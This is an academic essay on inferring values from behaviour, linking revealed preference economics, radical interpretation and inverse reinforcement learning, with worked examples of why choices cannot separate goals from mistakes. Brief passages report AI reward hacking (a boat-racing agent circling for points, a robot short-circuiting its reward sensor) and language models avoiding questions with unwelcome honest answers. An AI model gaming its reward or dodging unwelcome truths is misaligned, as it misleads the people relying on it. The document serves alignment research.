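# Revealed preference, behavioural welfare economics and radical interpretation as precedents for inferring human values

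## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Inferring a person's values from her behaviour means working backwards from what she does to what she wants. Economists do this when they infer shoppers' and savers' preferences from their choices. Philosophers have asked how an observer who starts with only someone's movements and sounds could work out what that person believes, wants and means. Since about 2000, computer scientists have used algorithms that take a record of human choices and return a goal for a machine to pursue. Researchers in all three fields face the same difficulty, because an observer sees only what a person does, which depends on her beliefs and how well she reasons as well as on what she wants.

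### Policies, rewards and planners

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a high score, provides a useful vocabulary for this problem. At each moment an agent, which may be a person or a program, is in some situation and takes an action, which leads, perhaps partly by chance, to the next situation. A *policy* is a rule saying what the agent does in each situation, including those it has not met yet. It therefore contains more than a record of past behaviour, and it is the most that watching the agent could ever reveal. Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how the two fields infer preferences from choices.

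A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent what the agent is trying to achieve. In chess, it can assign 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. *Utility* in economics is a similar number, which is higher the more a person likes an outcome. Rewards usually arrive step by step and the agent adds them up, often giving later ones less weight, while economists tend to assign utility to an outcome as a whole.

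Most actions have uncertain results, so an agent's choices depend partly on her *beliefs*. A belief here is the probability an agent gives to a possible state of the world or a consequence of acting. An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible result by the probability she gives it, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Her probabilities may be badly wrong. For example, someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may be acting on a bad forecast rather than an unusual dislike of rain.

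A reward function specifies a goal, and something has to turn that goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the *planner*. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A perfect planner would return the best possible policy for any R. People forget things, look at most a few moves ahead, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and act on false beliefs, and a human's planner includes all of these limitations. Any pair of planner and reward function that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of that policy.

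One policy can be decomposed into a reward function and a planner in several ways. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She might be a beginner trying hard to win, with the ordinary reward function and a poor planner. She might also be an aunt who wants her nephew to win, with the reverse reward function and a good planner. An observer who sees only the board can't tell which explanation is correct.

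### One product, several ingredients

A driver leaves the motorway for a slower road along the coast. She may like looking at the sea, she may wrongly believe that the motorway is shut, or she may know both roads but have made a mistake when comparing the times. A navigation service built to help her should suggest the coast road again tomorrow in the first case, and in the other two it should tell her that the motorway is open and twenty minutes quicker. The right suggestion therefore depends on why she took the coast road, but her choice is compatible with all three explanations.

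Economists who model choices over time, in the notation that Rawat and Rust use, treat a policy as a function of a reward function, beliefs about what follows from each action, and a discount factor that fixes how much the future counts. Inferring values means working backwards from the observed policy to these three unknowns, and different combinations of them can fit the same behaviour. The formula makes the inference easier by assuming that the agent maximises, so it allows for false beliefs but not for mistakes in calculation. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner allows for both, but this leaves the observer with more to guess.

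More observation can make some explanations less likely. If the driver hears on the radio that the motorway is open and still turns off, it is less likely that she does so because she believes it is closed. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of someone's policy does not determine her reward function unless the observer adds a *normative assumption*, a premise about her goals or errors that the observer cannot learn from her behaviour.

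### How machines learn a reward function

Programmers took up the problem because reward functions are hard to write well by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, which nobody knows how to express as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. A formula that looks right may also reward the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained on the game's score never finished the course, because it could score highly while driving in circles and crashing.

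Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would account for the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the simplest case, a demonstrator who behaves optimally. They described the set of all reward functions under which no other policy would have done better. This set is inconveniently large, and it includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among the candidates, they looked for a reward function that puts the demonstrator's policy as far ahead of the alternatives as possible. They fairly called this a heuristic, since nothing about the demonstrator implies that her goals must favour her policy by such a wide margin.

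Real demonstrators do not always choose the best option, so most later work assumes that their choices are noisy. The usual model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. She is slightly less likely to choose a slightly worse option, and she rarely chooses a terrible one. A single parameter sets how noisy her choices are, from choosing at random to always choosing the best option.

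Under that assumption, a common procedure starts with the programmer listing features of a route, such as distance, traffic and hills, and guessing how much weight the driver gives each. The algorithm computes how a noisily rational driver with those weights would behave, and compares the amount of each feature on the computed trips with the amount on the real ones. If the real drivers climbed fewer hills, it increases the penalty on hills and tries again, stopping when the totals agree. Rawat and Rust report that an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in trips held back for testing. A much larger system, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. These are good results for prediction and recommendation, but a model can predict a driver's turns very well and still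 be wrong about why she makes them.

The other main method starts from comparisons, and it suits tasks that people can recognise but could not perform. Nobody can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip by doing one. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of the program's own attempts, and asked which was better. They supposed that a rater's answers depend on a hidden reward, added up over the length of the clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two clips, then

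P(rater prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to judgements instead of actions. The formula predicts that raters will prefer a clip whose total reward is one unit higher about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is three units higher about 95 per cent. A neural network supplies the reward estimates, and training adjusts it until the formula's probabilities fit the raters' answers as closely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learner trains on the current reward estimate, raters compare new clips, and the cycle repeats. Raters took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

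Raters sometimes make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. To allow for them, the researchers added an assumption about the planner by hand, namely that a rater answers at random one time in ten.

The same approach later became famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the technique with the success of ChatGPT's release. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against that reward model. This method is now one part of a longer training process. The difficulty with the coast road remains, however, because picking one answer over another is also behaviour. A rater who picks a confident falsehood may like falsehoods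 or, more probably, may have believed it.

### Three fields and what they want the answer for

As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, both methods rest on an idea from economics: a person's choices show what she prefers, and numbers can represent those preferences. Economists call the ranking they infer from her choices her *revealed preference*, and they want it mainly to judge public policy. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so economists had little experience of lower rates to learn from. A team that included Rust used Danes' car purchases under the high tax to estimate what they wanted from a car, then calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

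Inferring preferences from choices works as long as the choices are consistent, and often they aren't. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a study of enrolment in company pension plans among American employees. When employees had to fill in a form to join, 49 per cent enrolled at first; when the company enrolled everyone who did not object, 86 per cent did. The plan was the same, so many employees would have revealed a preference for joining or for not joining, depending on the enrolment rule. Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge what is good for people despite such inconsistencies, either by correcting for their supposed mistakes or by looking for criteria that do not require anyone to say which choices were mistaken.

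In philosophy the corresponding project is *radical interpretation*, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed in the 1970s. The interpreter starts with only non-mental facts, such as how a person moves, what sounds she makes and what is going on around her, and has to work out her beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her words together. The interpreter can't learn what she believes from what she says without knowing what her words mean, and can't work out what they mean without some idea of what she believes. Davidson addressed this with a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which the person is largely rational and largely right. Both philosophers wanted to know what it is about a creature and its surroundings that makes it true that it believes one thing and desires another. They weren't trying to advise governments or help the person get what she wants.

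AI researchers face a harder version of the problem because they want an objective that a machine can pursue to do better than people. If a machine only had to do what people do, it could copy their policy without inferring their goals. But as *What is ambitious value learning?* explains, imitation can at best match human performance. To do better than people by their own standards, a machine has to pursue what they were trying to achieve when they fell short, so someone has to identify where they fell short.

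These purposes also allow for different amounts of doubt. An economist may report that the evidence does not rank two options. A philosopher may conclude that when two interpretations fit all the facts equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. But if a machine simply maximises whatever reward function it has, choosing between two reward functions that fit the evidence means choosing between two courses of action, one of which may be very bad.

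### Joe in the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food on the counter affects what people take. She has to arrange the food somehow, and could do it to make her customers best off, at random, or maliciously, to make them fat. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, add a customer called Joe, who prefers whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently and would pay a little extra for it.

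Suppose Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever comes first on the counter. He never takes the stale sandwich when either is available, and he says he wants to eat less sugar. Economists call the order of the food a *frame*, a feature of the situation that they treat as irrelevant to how good the options are. Moving a food to the front doesn't change how sweet or healthy it is.

Joe's choices fit several accounts of what he wants. Perhaps he wants fruit, as his remark about sugar suggests, and gives in to appetite on cake days. Perhaps he wants cake, and his remark only repeats what people usually say about sugar. He may not care which he gets, in which case taking the first one saves trouble and is no mistake, though it is then odd that he would pay extra. He may like having what is at the front, so that the order always mattered to him. Or he may have had no preference between cake and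 fruit until he saw the counter. He never takes the sandwich, but even concluding that he doesn't want it presumes that he is not hopelessly bad at getting what he wants. Watching him at the counter for another month would not settle the matter, because the director can already predict everything he will take.

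## What do consistent choices reveal?

Joe's choices conflict, so the cafeteria director can't work out what he wants. A customer who takes the fruit wherever it is placed seems much easier to understand. Economists have worked out exactly when a set of choices is consistent, and they have usually treated a consistent person's choices as the measure of what is good for her. The mathematics has held up well, but the step from consistency to welfare needs assumptions that no record of choices can test.

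### Samuelson's programme

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by supposing that each buyer ranks every bundle of goods she might buy, then chooses the highest-ranked one she can afford. They described this ranking with a utility function, but nobody could observe the ranking or measure the utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". He wanted to derive the same predictions about demand from conditions on buyers' observable behaviour alone.

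His main condition is now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, her choice reveals that she prefers x to y. Under the weak axiom, she then never takes y when she could have afforded x.

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a buyer takes 2 apples and 4 pears for 10. She could have had 6 apples and 1 pear for 8. A week later apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she takes the 6 apples and 1 pear for 13, although her earlier basket would now cost only 8. Each week she turned down the basket she chose in the other week, so she violates the axiom. If she prefers more fruit, indifference between the baskets can't explain her choices, because in the first week she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining 2 on extra apples. No single ranking of baskets in which more fruit is better fits both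 purchases. She may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, or her tastes may have changed during the week.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a longer circle. Here a shopper with 4 coins makes three trips to buy two items:

| Trip | Prices of apple, bread, cheese | She buys | She could also afford | Too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | apple and cheese (4) | apple and bread (3) | bread and cheese (5) |
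| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | apple and bread (4) | bread and cheese (3) | apple and cheese (5) |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | bread and cheese (4) | apple and cheese (3) | apple and bread (5) |

No two of these trips conflict, but together they put apple and cheese above apple and bread, apple and bread above bread and cheese, and bread and cheese above apple and cheese. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles in 1950 by extending Samuelson's condition to chains of purchases. Beck notes that the extended theory has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson wanted to replace.

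Economists who test choice data for consistency now mostly use the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. If a chain of purchases runs from x to z, and the buyer could have afforded the next bundle each time, then under this axiom she never buys z when x would have cost strictly less. Because the rule only excludes cases where x costs strictly less, a buyer can be indifferent between two bundles that cost the same and still satisfy it.

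### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom is all that a finite record of purchases can test. According to his theorem, the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes each one the best the buyer could afford at the time. A well-behaved function is continuous, rises with the amount of each good, and is concave, so that mixing two equally good bundles never gives a worse one.

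The economist can check this by looking for two numbers for each purchase, a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which represents the worth of one more unit of money. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

If the buyer could have afforded xₛ when she chose xₜ, the bracket is zero or negative, so xₛ has no more utility than xₜ. For the buyer of apples and pears, the two conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 5λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

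When suitable numbers do exist, they supply the utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ).

The bundle xₜ that the buyer chose at purchase t scores Uₜ, and no other bundle she could have afforded scores higher. Economists fit similar functions to past choices to predict what people will buy at prices they have not yet faced.

Usually many utility functions fit the same purchases, and they can give different rankings of bundles the buyer has never chosen. The existence of a utility function also doesn't show that the buyer was maximising anything. A traveller might, for example, choose hotels with a checklist. She strikes out the hotels without quiet rooms, unless that would leave none, then does the same for breakfast and for being near the station. She never weighs one advantage against another, but she always books a hotel with the highest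 total if quiet scores 4 points, breakfast 2 and being near the station 1. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, uses checklists to make the point that a simple procedure can satisfy the weak axiom without any coherent objective behind it.

### Consistent with what?

People can also break the weak axiom for good reasons. Dietrich and List describe a guest who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large piece, she takes the medium one. She has now chosen small over medium and medium over small, but both times she followed the same simple aim of having as much cake as she can without being greedy.

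Amartya Sen generalised from cases like this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that two choices, unlike two statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves, because whether they clash depends on what the chooser is trying to do. The chooser can also learn something from the menu. In one of his examples, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she chooses to go. If he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away, because she has learned something about him from the offer. Her choices violate the weak axiom, but an observer who knows her aims can see that they are sensible.

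An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely. "The medium piece when it is the largest" and "the medium piece when there is a larger one" become two different options, and the polite guest ranks the small piece above the first and below the second. But if the description may include every feature of the menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no choices can violate the axiom. To decide which features to include, the economist needs some idea of what matters to the guest, which is what he hoped to learn from her choices.

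### What a rational person's choices leave out

Suppose a person satisfies every axiom and makes no mistakes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that her choices still can't reveal which situations are good for her, because any behaviour is compatible with any claim about which environments improve her well-being.

Kőszegi and Rabin start from the fact that a policy usually changes what people can choose from, so judging the policy means comparing menus. Economists have traditionally assumed that an apple is worth the same to someone whatever else she could have had. Kőszegi and Rabin drop this assumption. Let h(x|X) be how well off she is when she takes x from menu X. If she is rational, she takes the option with the highest h on each menu. Her choice shows how the options on X compare when X is the menu, but not how any of them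 compares with an option taken from another menu, Z. Adding a million to h for every option on Z would therefore change none of her choices, but it would make Z the best menu she could face.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, state as a theorem that for any record of choices, however large, and any menu in it, a perfectly rational person could have made all those choices and still have been happiest facing that menu. The result is trivial once stated, as they note, but economists had rarely stated it.

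Their extreme example concerns a woman who can have cake or a painful early death. Her utilities are

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

She takes cake whenever she can, yet she would be best off if death were her only option. Offering her a choice between the menu {death} and the menu {cake, death} would not reveal this. She would choose the menu with cake and then eat the cake, because the offer itself puts cake within her reach and she wanted it out of reach. When well-being depends only on the outcomes available to a person and the one she gets, choosing between menus is equivalent to choosing from all the items on them. Bernheim makes the same observation. Offering menus of menus repeats the problem.

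Common sense is enough to dismiss the woman who would like to be doomed. Temptation is harder to dismiss. Someone might take candy from a menu of candy and an apple, but be better off if the apple were all there was:

u(apple | {apple}) > u(candy | {candy, apple}) > u(apple | {candy, apple}).

A woman may be bothered by having candy nearby, yet find resisting it worse than eating it. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled temptation by letting people choose their menus in advance. Their model implies that someone who keeps candy on the menu is no worse off for having it there. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the woman may feel weak whenever she restricts her own options. She would then keep candy on every menu she chose, exactly like someone who is fond of candy and feels no temptation. Removing sweets from a shop's checkout would help her and deprive the candy lover, but the shopkeeper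 could not tell the two customers apart from their choices.

The same gap opens in dealings between people. Bernheim writes a person's well-being from taking x as

f(x) − α(g(best) − g(x)),

where f is how much she enjoys the outcome, g is how virtuous it is, g(best) is the virtue of the most virtuous option available, and α is a large number that measures her guilt at falling short of it. Say she can split a prize fairly or keep it all. Let g be 1 for the fair split and 0 for keeping everything, let α be 100, and let f be 5 for the fair split and 10 for keeping everything. Splitting gives her 5 and keeping everything gives her −90, so she splits. If somebody else simply hands her the whole prize, she has no reason for guilt and gets 10. Now lower the enjoyment of having it all from 10 to 1. She makes the same choice, but she is worse off when somebody hands her the whole prize. Her choices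 depend entirely on g, while the well-being she ends up with depends entirely on f.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite experimental evidence, some of it from Rabin's earlier work, that most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. These people may still dislike coming out behind, but dislike hurting a stranger even more. If so, they would be happier if the experimenter gave everyone $10 without offering a choice. Some support for this comes from surveys in which people report less satisfaction when the other party gets more.

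Kőszegi and Rabin call their examples boundary cases and regard the traditional assumption as good enough for many purposes. Where it is doubtful, they would add other evidence, such as reported happiness. One study they cite found that people who were statistically likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. Happiness reports have their own faults, but unlike choices made within each menu, they allow comparisons between people facing different menus.

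Kőszegi and Rabin's argument is in one way stronger than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which obtains different reward functions from one policy by varying the planner. Kőszegi and Rabin assume a perfect planner, and the person's choices still don't determine her welfare. To get this result, they have to let her reward depend on the options she turned down.

### A rational copy of any mistake

If every pattern of choice has a rational explanation, so does every pattern that looks like a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to come up tails after several heads. After three heads, their bettor picks a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With a fair coin, her bet is worth $102.50 on average and the other $105. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she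 has seen no flips she picks the more valuable bet.

Economists who think the bettor holds a false belief about coins can conclude that she would be better off betting on a fresh coin, even if bets on one side of it paid a dollar less, because she would at least choose well there. This assumes that how much she values money does not depend on coin flips. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists need assumptions of this sort to detect mistakes.

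Suppose instead that she has no false beliefs and simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. This rational "replicator" model predicts the same bets. It also supports the same advice if the economist assumes that she is happier betting when she has seen no flips. If the economist instead assumes that watching a streak thrills her, the model implies that she is better off with the old coin.

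The method is quite general. A theory of mistakes specifies, for each menu, what a person will choose and how well off she will be. A rational model can reproduce both by assigning, on each menu, that same level of well-being to the option she chooses and a lower level to every other option. In this model she maximises on every menu and is exactly as well off as in the theory of mistakes. Raising or lowering all the values on one menu can then reverse its welfare ranking relative to another, as in the theorem.

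Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the mistake theory of the gambler's fallacy because it predicts new choices. An economist who knows that the bettor expects tails can predict how she will bet when the prizes are apples and oranges, whereas one who treats her as rational has to posit a new taste each time the prizes change. This is a good reason to prefer the mistake theory, but it depends on general standards for theories as well as on her bets.

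Other cases are less clear. Someone who would be better off without candy but never gives it up may foolishly expect to resist it, or may know that she won't and hate restraining herself. People who move to a richer neighbourhood may end up less happy because they wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Or they may have foreseen the envy and moved anyway, because they refused to let it decide where they lived. In simple settings, an economist can't tell which explanation is right from the choice or the unhappiness that followed.

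### Welfare as choice by definition

Gul and Pesendorfer reject the idea that economists should look behind choices for welfare. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), they argue that saying an option has higher utility for someone means only that she would choose it, whether from a wish to be happy, a sense of duty or a religious impulse. The economist Noah Smith (Noahpinion, 2015) distinguishes two practices they oppose: using findings from neuroscience and psychology to confirm or reject economic models, and using them to set up new criteria of welfare such as happiness. Gul and Pesendorfer do accept that economists can take ideas from psychology when building models. They continued the argument in *Welfare without Happiness* (*American Economic Review*, 2007).

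This position has much in its favour. Economic data mostly consist of choices. An economist who keeps to the definition can still ask whether a different tax or market rule would give people more of what they would choose, without ever having to tell them that they are wrong about their own lives. The definition also removes the problem in the cake example, because if "better off" means "would choose", the woman is better off with cake and there is no hidden fact about her welfare for the economist to miss.

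Most people don't use "welfare" in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense. A health minister who hears that removing sweets from checkouts reduces welfare will assume that shoppers end up worse off, but on their definition the claim means only that some shoppers would have chosen sweets. Kőszegi and Rabin object that economists routinely teach which institutions make people better off, and that it isn't modest to do so while refusing to examine the psychology behind the claim. *How mindless is standard economics really?* also challenges Gul and Pesendorfer's account of economics, arguing that standard theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition also gives no answer about Joe, who chooses both ways.

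Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends revealed preference as an account of what economists mean by "preference". Critics object that choices depend on beliefs, as when the driver takes the coast road because she wrongly thinks the motorway is shut. Thoma concedes that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, but holds that a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in the agent's choices among options described this way. On this view, the driver chose the coast road over a closed motorway. Economists should also include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice, such as whether a piece of cake is the largest on the plate. This approach lets economists stay neutral about disputed psychological processes and apply the same theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

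Beck replies that the features that would change someone's choice are the features she cares about, so Thoma's economist needs the information about motives that the theory was supposed to do without. He also presses the objection that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain many facts by bringing them under a single pattern, without naming a cause.

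Thoma's position seems workable for prediction. An economist who finds that the guest avoids the largest piece can predict her next choice without settling whether politeness is a feeling or a habit. But this way of describing options makes it harder to infer welfare. Once "an apple when there was candy" and "an apple when there was nothing else" are separate options, no menu can contain both, so her choices can't show which one leaves her better off.

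### Consistency in language models

Researchers now run similar tests on AI systems. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of questions or work tasks and had each model start on the one it picked. On the questions, more capable models were less likely to choose in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A (a correlation of −0.67). Some models, rather like Joe, strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the work tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 13. As with the hotel checklist, a single ranking fits the choices of a model that rarely chooses in a circle fairly well, but it doesn't show what produced those choices. For instance, all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest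 answer would be unwelcome. They might do so from something like concern for the person asking, or from a habit they picked up when raters rewarded pleasant answers. Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that a model is better off with the tasks it picks, or that it can be well or badly off at all. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose.

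## Why can behaviour not tell a goal from a mistake?

Kőszegi and Rabin showed that even a perfectly rational person's choices may not determine her welfare if it depends on the options she turned down. Real people also make mistakes, and an observer who knows nothing about the kind of mistakes someone makes cannot use her behaviour to rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann released a one-line proof of this in 2017 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Most of their paper addresses the obvious reply that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation, and that part is easier to dispute than the proof.

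### Every goal fits every policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a person has a finite list of actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and her policy always picks the same action in the same situation. Her policy can still depend on her past, because a situation can include everything that has happened so far.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so he would learn nothing more by watching her longer. They assume this to separate the problem from an ordinary shortage of data.

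Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a person's policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

An observer could rule out some explanations of a person's behaviour by assuming that she plans perfectly, but then no behaviour could prove that assumption wrong. If a driver missed her turning, the observer would conclude that she wanted to miss it. Similarly, a bettor's gambler's fallacy could be read as a taste for certain bets.

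Probabilities don't get him out of this either. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, he has to add up over all the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last term is the probability he gives each planner before seeing her act. He can't calculate the sum without it, and he can't get it from her behaviour.

### Six decompositions of Joe

Suppose Joe's cafeteria has cake, fruit and a stale sandwich, but displays only two of them at a time. His rewards are 1 for fruit, 0.6 for cake and 0 for the sandwich, and his planner adds 0.5 to the food in front and picks the higher total. When cake is in front of fruit, cake scores 1.1 and fruit 1, so he takes the cake. When fruit is in front of cake, fruit scores 1.5 and cake 0.6, so he takes the fruit. The sandwich scores only 0.5 even when it is in front, so he never takes it. These numbers reproduce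 all his choices, and on this account Joe wants fruit and takes cake by mistake.

If we swap the numbers, so that cake is worth 1 and fruit 0.6, the same planner makes the same choices, but this Joe wants cake and takes fruit by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three further pairs of planner and reward function, which they call degenerate, that anyone can build for any policy. An *indifferent planner* follows the policy whatever the reward function is, so it can be paired with a reward of zero for everything. A *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and it produces the policy if the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it produces the policy if the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything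 else.

The anti-greedy pair is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If −p is given the negative of the original reward function, the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). Every compatible pair (p, R) therefore has a negated counterpart (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour from the opposite goal. The table shows what a helper would serve Joe if it took each reward function to be what he wants.

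| Decomposition | Joe's rewards | How Joe chooses | What a helper would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit lover | fruit 1, cake 0.6, sandwich 0 | adds 0.5 to the food in front, takes the highest | fruit |
| Cake lover | cake 1, fruit 0.6, sandwich 0 | adds 0.5 to the food in front, takes the highest | cake |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | follows his routine, whatever he wants | anything, or nothing |
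| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever he takes from that counter, 0 for the rest | takes the highest | whatever he would have taken |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for whatever he takes from that counter, 0 for the rest | takes the lowest | whatever he would have left |
| Negated fruit lover | fruit −1, cake −0.6, sandwich 0 | reverses the signs, then chooses like the fruit lover | the stale sandwich |

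Nobody who has met Joe would believe the last row, but his choices fit it exactly as well as they fit the first.

### How much a helper can lose

A helper's *regret* is the gap between the reward it gets for Joe and the most it could have got. Suppose the helper can't tell the fruit lover from the negated fruit lover. Serving fruit gives a regret of 0 for the fruit lover and 1 for the negated fruit lover. Cake gives 0.4 and 0.6, and the sandwich gives 1 and 0. The two figures always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Tossing a coin between fruit and the sandwich makes both 0.5 on average, and no strategy guarantees less.

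The general version comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers the maximum reward. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and they pair each reward function R with its reverse, 1 − R. Over t steps, the totals that a policy earns under R and under the reverse add up to t. Let M be the highest total anyone could earn under R and m the lowest. A policy that earns G then has a regret of M − G under R and of G − m under the reverse. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the reward function with the widest gap between M and m gives, for every policy π,

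max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the left side takes the worst reward function for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of policy and reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human behaviour by treating it as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. The bound requires a full set of reward functions to be possible, which their first theorem guarantees. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a very small example of the same kind. An agent can be in one of two states, either of which might be the only one with any value. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state matters.

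These are worst cases. A helper that assigns a probability of one in a million to the negated Joe can reasonably serve fruit, but that probability must come from something other than Joe's choices.

### Why more environments do not help

Researchers already knew that one policy fits many reward functions even when the agent is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the causes into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so nobody needs to choose between them. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the agent never faces a choice that would reveal its preferences. A driver who takes a fast, flat road over a slow, hilly one has shown nothing about how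 she would trade time against hills. Her choice between a fast, hilly road and a slow, flat one would show this. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose any environments needs only a small number to remove all the experimental ambiguity.

Later work gives more detail for noisily rational agents. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what an observer can't determine from a single environment, however much data he has. He can assign any number to each state, add it to the agent's reward for being there, and subtract the discounted number expected for the next state. Over time these changes cancel, except for the starting state's number, so the agent behaves as before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that combining several environments reduces this ambiguity. Rawat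 and Rust report another proof that, if the environments differ enough, a learned reward function carries over to new ones even when the observer hasn't fully identified it.

In all these results the observer knows the planner. Without that knowledge, a new environment only adds more situations to the policy, and the one-line proof covers the longer policy too. Suppose Joe finds all three foods on the counter, with the sandwich in front. If he is the fruit lover, he scores fruit at 1, cake at 0.6 and the sandwich at 0.5, so he takes the fruit. If he is the cake lover, he takes the cake. This test would be decisive if the director knew that Joe's planner adds 0.5 to whatever is in front. But if she doesn't know this and Joe takes the cake, she can keep the fruit lover's rewards and change the planner instead. Perhaps the sight of a stale sandwich makes Joe grab the sweetest thing within reach.

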